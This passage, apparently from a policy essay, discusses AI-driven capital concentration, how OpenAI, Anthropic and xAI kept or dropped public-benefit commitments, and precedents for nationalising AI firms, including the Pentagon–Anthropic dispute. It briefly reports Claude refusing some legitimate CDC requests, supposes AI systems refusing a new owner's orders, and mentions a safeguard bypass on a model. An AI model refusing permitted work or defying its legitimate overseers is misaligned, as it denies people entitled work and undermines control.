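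In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this objection would fail if AI and robots could do every job. Owners could then build machines to use their other machines. A simple version treats capital and labour as perfect substitutes:

total income = r × K + w × L

Here K is the amount of capital, r the return on each unit, L the number of workers and w their wage. Suppose that workers start with 60% of total income, and that r, w and L then stay the same while K grows. When K has grown tenfold, workers have about 13% of income, and when it has grown a hundredfold, they have about 1.5%. Their wages have not fallen, but the growth has gone to the owners of capital.

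Differences in saving would then have a large effect on inequality. If one person has $1 million and reinvests a full 10% return each year, she has about $117 million after 50 years. Someone who starts with $10,000 and earns the same return but spends half of it has about $115,000. The ratio of their wealth has grown from 100 to more than 1,000. Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital or its income may be almost the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

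Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power would depend more on its chips than on its population, because money could buy labour directly. The same should be true of companies, which could grow without persuading anyone to work for them.

Some economists also expect labour's share of income to fall but are less worried about workers' incomes. In his 2025 model of an economy with AGI, Pascual Restrepo found that wages would move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, while labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Workers could still be better off on average than before AGI. This is an important reply to predictions of mass poverty, but it does little to answer concerns about control. Even if their incomes doubled, workers would have a negligible share of the money available for lobbying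 or buying companies.

Others doubt that automation will be complete. People may continue to pay for human teachers, carers or performers even when machines are cheaper. William Baumol's work on the arts explains how such jobs can take a growing share of spending as their cost rises relative to that of machine-made goods. Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years because it would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks. AI has improved greatly since, so his estimate is now a poor guide to what it can do, but companies may still be slow to reorganise their work around it.

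Labour's share also doesn't measure how concentrated ownership is. If every citizen owned an equal part of the capital, labour's share could fall to zero without making anyone poorer than anyone else. The prediction of extreme inequality depends on who owns the capital when automation happens and whether governments later tax it.

### Keeping a share without seizing power

Private owners might stay in control even if they never pulled further ahead. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption" using a world in which people controlled 99% of resources and AI systems with other goals controlled 1%. If people could copy any strategy that worked for those systems, they could expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the future. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes "steal" an opponent's winning strategy by using it first.

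The same reasoning applies to owners. Suppose that private investors hold 90% of the world's AI capital, public funds hold 10%, and both can buy the same chips, use the same AI systems and earn the same returns. In 50 years the division will still be 90 to 10, without anyone cheating, seizing power or changing the law. This is the case where g equals 1 in the model of computing power above. The initial shares matter as long as these conditions last, so the outcome is path dependent even without self-reinforcement.

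Christiano gave many reasons why the assumption could fail. One is that AI systems might be easier to align with some goals than with others. A private owner can measure profit every day, but a public fund that wants to improve people's lives has a much harder goal to give its AI. Public funds may also be unable to buy shares in the most profitable companies before they list on a stock exchange. If private capital grew by 8% a year and public capital by 6%, the public share of capital would fall from 10% to about 4% in 50 years.

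The assumption can also fail in the public's favour, because a state, unlike private investors, can tax. If it took 2% of private AI capital each year and invested the proceeds at the same return, the private share would fall from 90% to about 33% in 50 years. Such a tax could reverse a very unequal start, provided that voters could pass it, keep it for decades and stop owners from moving their capital out of reach.

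## How AI companies' commitments to shared benefit have held up

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all accepted a legal duty to the public while they were small. Founders can do this easily at that stage because they have little profit to give away and few investors to object. But all three then needed a lot of capital, and investors expect profits and often a say in decisions. Their early commitments are therefore a test of whether terms set at the start can last.

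### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so any surplus had to go to the mission. Musk, one of the founders, contributed $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board that year.

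OpenAI raised roughly $130 million in donations, far less than it expected to spend on computing. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also kept full control of the subsidiary.

### Five days in November 2023

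The nonprofit's directors used that control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The board took Altman back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

OpenAI's board kept its legal power, but the employees could make it useless. They also had a financial reason to do so, because many were about to sell their stakes in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The nonprofit had given up only some of the profits in 2019, but doing so created a group of people who would lose money if it used the control it had kept.

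In a paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI's board to the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, who could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever responded by giving the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, and later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the directors hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

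This argument is only partly convincing in OpenAI's case. Altman would also have stayed in charge if the directors had done nothing. By acting, they lost their seats and perhaps some of the safety researchers who later resigned.

### What the charity gave up in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected. OpenAI then changed the plan, and on 28 October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests.

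The restructuring removed the caps on profit. The Foundation exchanged its claim to all profit above the caps for its 26% stake and the warrant, while Microsoft, employees and other investors got the rest of the equity.

Whether this was a good exchange for the Foundation depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Let V be the total it ever pays out to its owners, and C the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. Ignoring the warrant and later share issues, the Foundation gets:

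- under the caps: V − C, or nothing if V is less than C
- with 26% of the shares: 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. Suppose C was $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the Foundation would get $312 billion from its shares, compared with $200 billion under the caps. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the Foundation would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion, though the warrant would make up part of the difference. The Foundation would therefore get more if OpenAI was moderately successful and much less if it was extremely successful, which was the outcome the caps were meant for.

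The Foundation also lost some control over who gets the technology. Microsoft's earlier licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft has access through 2032 to OpenAI's models, including any built after AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, though OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

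### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for more than a year with the help of an outside law firm and an investment bank. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained. OpenAI made similar ones in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The most important are:

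- The Foundation keeps its power to choose the company's directors. The company also needs its approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors, with a few exceptions.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board.
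- The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, or to weaken its own right to appoint directors.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who may trade off the public benefit against profit.

Jennings had this influence because the founders set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, she would have had no such role, and its owners could have restructured it as they liked. In this case an early commitment lasted, at least over control.

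California is entitled to notice but has no veto, so it would have to persuade a court in San Francisco to stop a change it disliked. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court in a dispute. But California and the Foundation can end their agreement whenever both consent in writing, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from it. California also has an interest in keeping OpenAI in the state. The memorandum mentions the thousands of jobs OpenAI provides there, and the 21-day rule also applies to moving its headquarters elsewhere. An attorney general might hesitate to enforce a condition if OpenAI threatened to leave.

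For everyday decisions, the Foundation has to enforce its own rights, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware required the Foundation to have at least two directors who are not on that board within a year. If six of eight Foundation directors sat on both boards, they would be supervising themselves and could outvote the other two. Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023, though he does not expect them to do anything drastic soon. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen has the opposite worry. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman failed, which supports Weissman's view that the control has little practical effect, though the attempt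 itself looks like a counterexample.

The Foundation has so far given away very little of its wealth. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes, or about $1 for every $4,000 of its stake and warrant. This is weak evidence about its intentions, since it received the stake and warrant only in late October and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded. It has also announced plans to spend $25 billion, mainly on health and protection against the risks of AI.

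A stock-market listing would test the conditions again. If OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors will pay, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the conditions. Altman put off a 2026 listing, saying that the company wanted to prioritise safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Because the chief executive made this decision, it does not show whether the Foundation could impose a similar delay on him.

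### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, a donor to OpenAI, also tried to enforce its original promise. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland decided unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so any harm to Musk had to occur after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. The jury found that any harm had occurred before those dates. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

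The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The verdict still matters to anyone trying to hold a company to its early commitments, because a company can move away from them in small steps. The first steps may start the limitations period while the harm is still small and uncertain, and by the time the harm is obvious, a donor may have lost the right to sue. Attorneys general have more time (ten years for such claims in California), but the two involved had already agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met their conditions.

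### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation rather than a charity, a form that gives outsiders little power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not customers or workers, can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so the listing made it much easier for a shareholder to sue.

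Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not consider its legal form sufficient, because it allows directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to it. Anthropic therefore created the trust, which now elects four of its seven directors. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace those four directors, who form a majority. According to Fried, some board decisions need more than a simple majority. If one of them needed two-thirds, the trust's four directors would need the vote of at least one of the other three, who are elected by the co-founders' votes.

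#### Who can overrule the trust

Under the 2023 terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this as a safeguard for shareholders. The required majority was to increase over time, because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful.

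People disagree about whether the safeguard is a flaw. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and had not published the details. Fried thinks the provision makes the trust workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in their preferred direction without going far enough to provoke a crisis like OpenAI's. Both may be right, since a trust that avoids conflict with investors may survive longer but will be least useful when profit and safety conflict most.

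The 2026 listing documents changed who is likely to overrule the trust. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees can now do it together, the risk comes less from outside investors and more from the people the trust supervises. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which might make them more sympathetic to the mission. But they also work for the founders, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive.

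Under the filing, once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* A hostile buyer would usually need two annual elections to win a majority of these seats. If the trust's special share disappeared too, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit. For now, the trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles director nominations.

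#### Profits and promises

Anthropic shares its wealth through channels other than the trust. The filing sets aside 5% of the shares for an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $55 billion at the offering price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares to charity. The pledged shares would be worth about $113 billion at the same price, but the pledge may be hard to enforce before the founders hand them over.

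On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He said the new money strengthened this resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi reads the filing as less firm, because Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too.

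Anthropic's accounts partly support both. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and a private share sale brought in about $105 billion more. According to The Tech Portal, $69.8 billion of its commitments for computing and other purchases fall due within 12 months. It could pay that even if it delayed its next model and lost many customers. But its commitments total about $895 billion, so roughly $660 billion still has to come from future sales or investors, which would make a long pause much harder to afford than a short one.

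### xAI drops its public duty

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. No charity held a claim on xAI and no trust appointed its directors, so its owners could drop the commitment without anyone else's approval.

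| Change | Right given up | Right kept | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The nonprofit's claim to profits below the caps | Profits above the caps; full control | The nonprofit's board; attorneys general |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Profits above the caps; the power to keep AGI from Microsoft | 26% of the shares and a warrant; appointing directors; halting releases | The Foundation's board; attorneys general, through the courts |
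| Anthropic, 2026 | Probably some of the trust's independence from founders and employees | Electing four of seven directors | The trustees; the company and some long-standing shareholders, through the courts |
| xAI, by 2024 | The duty to weigh a public benefit | None | Its shareholders, who could also end it |

### Did the companies have to give these rights up?

The companies' main defence is that they could not have built frontier systems, and so would have had no benefits from them to share, without outside capital. OpenAI argued in December 2024 that it needed more money than it had ever imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. Its early finances support its claim about needing more money. Altman has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so all the donations OpenAI ever received would have paid for little more than that one model.

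Anthropic's finances also support the view that reaching the frontier takes more money than charities can give, though less strongly than the size of its fundraising suggests. The company raised $124 million in its first large round in 2021 and $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). By the end of June 2026, it had used about $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. That is about 70 times what OpenAI's donors had given. Most charities could not provide that much, but a rich government or the very largest foundations could. The full cost of reaching the frontier was higher, because cloud companies paid for many of the data centres.

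AI companies can raise capital without accepting every term that investors ask for. OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control, but the attorneys general prevented it. The company then raised tens of billions of dollars at a valuation of $852 billion, up from about $500 billion at the time of the restructuring. Anthropic raised even more with a trust that elects most of its board. Investors seem willing to accept limits on their control if they expect large enough profits.

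Investors may be less willing to accept limits on the profits themselves. SoftBank could have cut a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025. OpenAI had itself agreed to this condition, which made its old terms more expensive to keep.

Fried sees OpenAI's structure as a result of this history. Once the founders chose a nonprofit, each later arrangement was the best they could manage given the previous one and the need for money. Nobody would have designed the resulting structure from scratch. Anthropic's founders could choose their structure freely and had seen what happened at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI veterans who founded companies after the crisis, chose to have no guardian who could overrule investors.

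Three companies are too few to estimate how often such commitments survive. If half of all such commitments lasted, three chosen at random would still all fail one time in eight. These three are also not independent, since Musk helped found OpenAI and Anthropic's founders used to work there. The list includes only companies that raised money, so it would miss a laboratory that kept strict terms and went bankrupt as a result. Several such cases would make the companies' defence much stronger.

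OpenAI's charity lost profit rights both times the company changed its structure to raise money, but it kept its right to appoint directors, which two attorneys general insisted on. xAI's commitment had no outside enforcer and lasted little more than a year. These cases suggest that a commitment is more likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it and does not profit from its removal, although Musk may have had other reasons for dropping xAI's. Better evidence would be a case in which OpenAI's charity or Anthropic's trust stopped a profitable release against the chief executive's wishes and the decision held.

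## What it would take to change ownership later

OpenAI's charity and Anthropic's trust leave most of the profits of both companies with private holders. A government that wanted to move such a company into public hands would need six things:

1. Legal power, meaning a law that permits the transfer and survives in court.
2. A price, and the money to pay it.
3. Physical reach, meaning officials who can enter the data centres and turn the machines on or off.
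4. The weights, the training methods and the know-how to use them.
5. Staff who stay.
6. AI systems that accept the new holder's instructions.

Iran had only some of what it needed to take control of its oil industry when its parliament nationalised it in 1951. It had a law, and it held the wells and the refinery at Abadan. But the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's technicians went home to Britain, and the company threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil. Output fell by more than 90% within two years. In 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister, and from 1954 a group of foreign companies ran the industry while Iran kept legal ownership.

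Taking over an AI company could go wrong in similar ways. Anthropic rents most of its servers, so a state that bought the company would mainly get contracts to use other companies' data centres. Someone could copy the weights while parliament was still debating the takeover. Researchers could leave for a rival immediately, because California law voids most agreements that forbid this kind of move. The AI systems might refuse the new owner's orders or keep obeying the old managers.

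If each requirement had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. Some failures are easier to repair than others. A government can raise its offer or hire new people, but it can't recall weights that have leaked.

### Leverage after the money is spent

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why foreign mining and oil companies so often lost the good terms they had negotiated, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, the host country needs its money and skill, so the company can demand a generous contract. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, so the government can demand more.

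Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to run, and brings in $300 million a year. The company won't build it unless it expects to keep $150 million a year after running costs, so the government can ask for at most $100 million a year. After the mine opens, the company does better by staying than by leaving as long as it keeps anything above running costs, so the government can ask for almost $250 million a year.

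A government that does this may find nobody willing to build the second mine. Vernon also thought that companies would keep their leverage longer where technology changed quickly, because the host would still need whatever they developed next. In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin tested the idea on manufacturers in developing countries and found that, unlike mining companies, they did not generally lose leverage over time.

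Some of the assets used to build and run AI are fixed in place, while others can move. A data centre's land, buildings and power lines stay where they are, but its chips, which make up most of the cost, are out of date within a few years. A host state that put pressure on the owner would therefore gain an asset that was quickly losing value. Model weights can be sent abroad over a network, and staff can move abroad too. Companies that own data centres, such as Amazon and Google, are therefore more exposed to pressure from a host state than companies that rent them, and a state would probably find it easier to tax data centres heavily than to capture an AI laboratory.

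Customers can also sink money, for example by rebuilding their software around one company's model, and the company's leverage over them then grows.

### How Saudi Arabia bought Aramco

In 1933 Saudi Arabia was poor and had no oil industry. It gave Standard Oil of California a 60-year concession in return for royalties and about £35,000 in gold up front. The venture found oil in 1938 and eventually became Aramco, which four American companies owned jointly.

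The terms then shifted in the Saudi state's favour, much as Vernon's theory predicts. From 1950 the state received half of the profits. Under a 1972 agreement it bought 25% of Aramco's operations in 1973 and was to reach 51% about a decade later. After the 1973 oil crisis it moved faster, raising its share to 60% in 1974 and taking full ownership by 1980, backdated to 1976.

The price was based on book value, the value of the wells and equipment in the company's accounts, and included nothing for the oil still in the ground. The state could easily pay, because oil prices had roughly quadrupled. The American companies had reason to accept, since Algeria, Libya and Iraq had recently nationalised foreign oil companies outright. The deal also gave the companies 21 cents a barrel for running the fields and the right to sell 80% of the output, according to the historian Daniel Yergin.

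Aramco kept its know-how because the Americans stayed on as contractors while Saudis took over the work. Ali al-Naimi, who joined as an office boy in 1947, became the company's first Saudi president in 1984. The whole process took about half a century.

A state could buy an AI company in stages too, and pay the old managers to run it for some years. But the United States could not pay book value, as Saudi Arabia did. That would cover Anthropic's cash and equipment but almost none of the profits investors expect, and the US Constitution requires more. Saudi Arabia could also wait for decades because its oil fields could not be moved, whereas an AI company that saw a staged purchase coming could move its newest weights and best people abroad before the second stage.

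### From public to private: uranium and plutonium

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the sole owner of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors under licence, but they had to lease the fuel from the government. In August 1964 Congress permitted private ownership, and by 1973 power companies had to own their fuel.

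The government's monopoly on owning nuclear material, which must have seemed permanent in 1946, lasted 18 years. Ending it easily met all the requirements, because the government already held the material and had the legal authority to give it up, the power industry wanted to own its fuel, and nobody had to be compensated. Control changed much less than ownership. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material, and the government kept the uranium enrichment plants until it sold the business in 1998.

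There are general reasons to expect public ownership to be easier to undo than private ownership, though one case can't establish it. A legislature can sell or give away what the state owns by passing a law, but to acquire a private company it also has to pay the owners. Congress avoided that cost in 1946 because government plants had produced nearly all the country's fissile material. Advanced AI systems are mostly privately owned, so Congress would have to pay to acquire them.

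### What US law allows

Congress has the power to nationalise a company. Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, which courts usually set at the property's market value at the time. Courts also interpret "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for a private development. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay for a copy of secret weights even if the company kept the original. Bills to give the public a partial stake, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's, raise some of the same questions.

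At the offering price, all of Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or roughly a fifth of what the federal government collects in a year. The government could borrow that much, and the company's profits might cover the interest. But the market price reflects expected profits that a public owner might not want to make. If the new agency planned to lower prices, or to slow development for safety, taxpayers would have paid for income it then gave up.

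A president who acted without Congress would probably lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion on which later courts have relied heavily, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against its will.

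Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before he had to give them back. Returning an AI company after eight weeks would not fully restore its owners' position, because the government could have copied the model weights on the first day.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some power over companies but does not transfer their shares or votes to the state. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The president can still require companies to fill defence orders before others and to provide information. President Joe Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

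It is also unclear whether the Act could force a company to supply AI without its usual restrictions, a question that almost reached a court in 2026. Regulations under the Act let a company refuse an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government might reply that national defence comes first.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

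The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities.

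On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

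#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon then issued two formal designations under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic preliminarily in March and on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

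The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon, two to one. The law in that case covers suppliers who might "manipulate" a system, and The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took the word to include simply controlling how the system operates. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant.

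Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage and spying. The majority's reading could apply to almost any software supplier that limits what its product does, which would give the government a strong threat against AI companies it does not want to own.

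On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

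For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December the company opened its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved security teams in the US public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

#### Who controlled Claude?

Anthropic had less control over military use than the Pentagon's complaints suggest. Its two restrictions were contract terms, and Anthropic might never have known if the military had broken them. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the terms technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude.

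But Anthropic also trains its models to behave in certain ways, and a customer can't undo this training by signing a different contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority feared that Anthropic might similarly change a model used by the military so that it refused tasks the Pentagon thought it had paid for. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that a supplier of critical military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. A buyer can reasonably demand this, but it can meet the demand by switching to another company.

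The Pentagon left Anthropic, but more slowly than planned. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move of classified work was being fast-tracked. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline and seven months after his order. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said that the military had still been using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. One difficulty was that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Vernon's bargain applies here to the customer, because the Pentagon had sunk its own effort into Claude.

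The government also gained less freedom than it had asked for. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts with the department forbid mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's terms may be looser than Anthropic's in their details, but the similarity supports Lin's view that the government was partly punishing a critic.

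The Pentagon therefore could not make Anthropic provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms, although it could damage the company's business. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it had no way to police the use of what it had already sold. If the Pentagon had owned Anthropic, it could have ordered the company to drop the restrictions and retrain Claude, and it would mainly have worried about how many researchers would resign.

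### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic's chief executive signed an agreement with President Trump. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it too. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
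- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common way of testing models. The accord therefore adds checks inside each company but gives the state no power to stop a release. A company that broke its promise would face only bad publicity.

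The accord could still affect later legislation. Its text suggests that turning the commitments into law may make sense, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) shows. A regulator could then use auditors and board committees that already existed. But companies could also cite the accord as a reason not to pass a law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a new federal task force that is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

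The government has also intervened without any settled procedure. In mid-2026 it ordered a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the problem. The Cairo Review's essay on nationalisation argues that the episode left it unclear who has authority to hold back a model. The essay predicts that the United States will move in stages, from reporting requirements to conditions on release and then to close integration with defence agencies, and will consider outright nationalisation only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

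Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, goes further and says that nationalisation has already begun, if the word includes public stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes. This definition is too broad to help much here, because a government can veto one release without the public getting any share of the profits, or hold a small non-voting stake that gives the public no say over the next release.

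### Why China may not need to nationalise

China's constitution lets the state take private property in the public interest and requires it to pay compensation according to law. The constitution does not set that compensation at market value, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. A Chinese AI company would therefore have little prospect of doing what Anthropic did in California.

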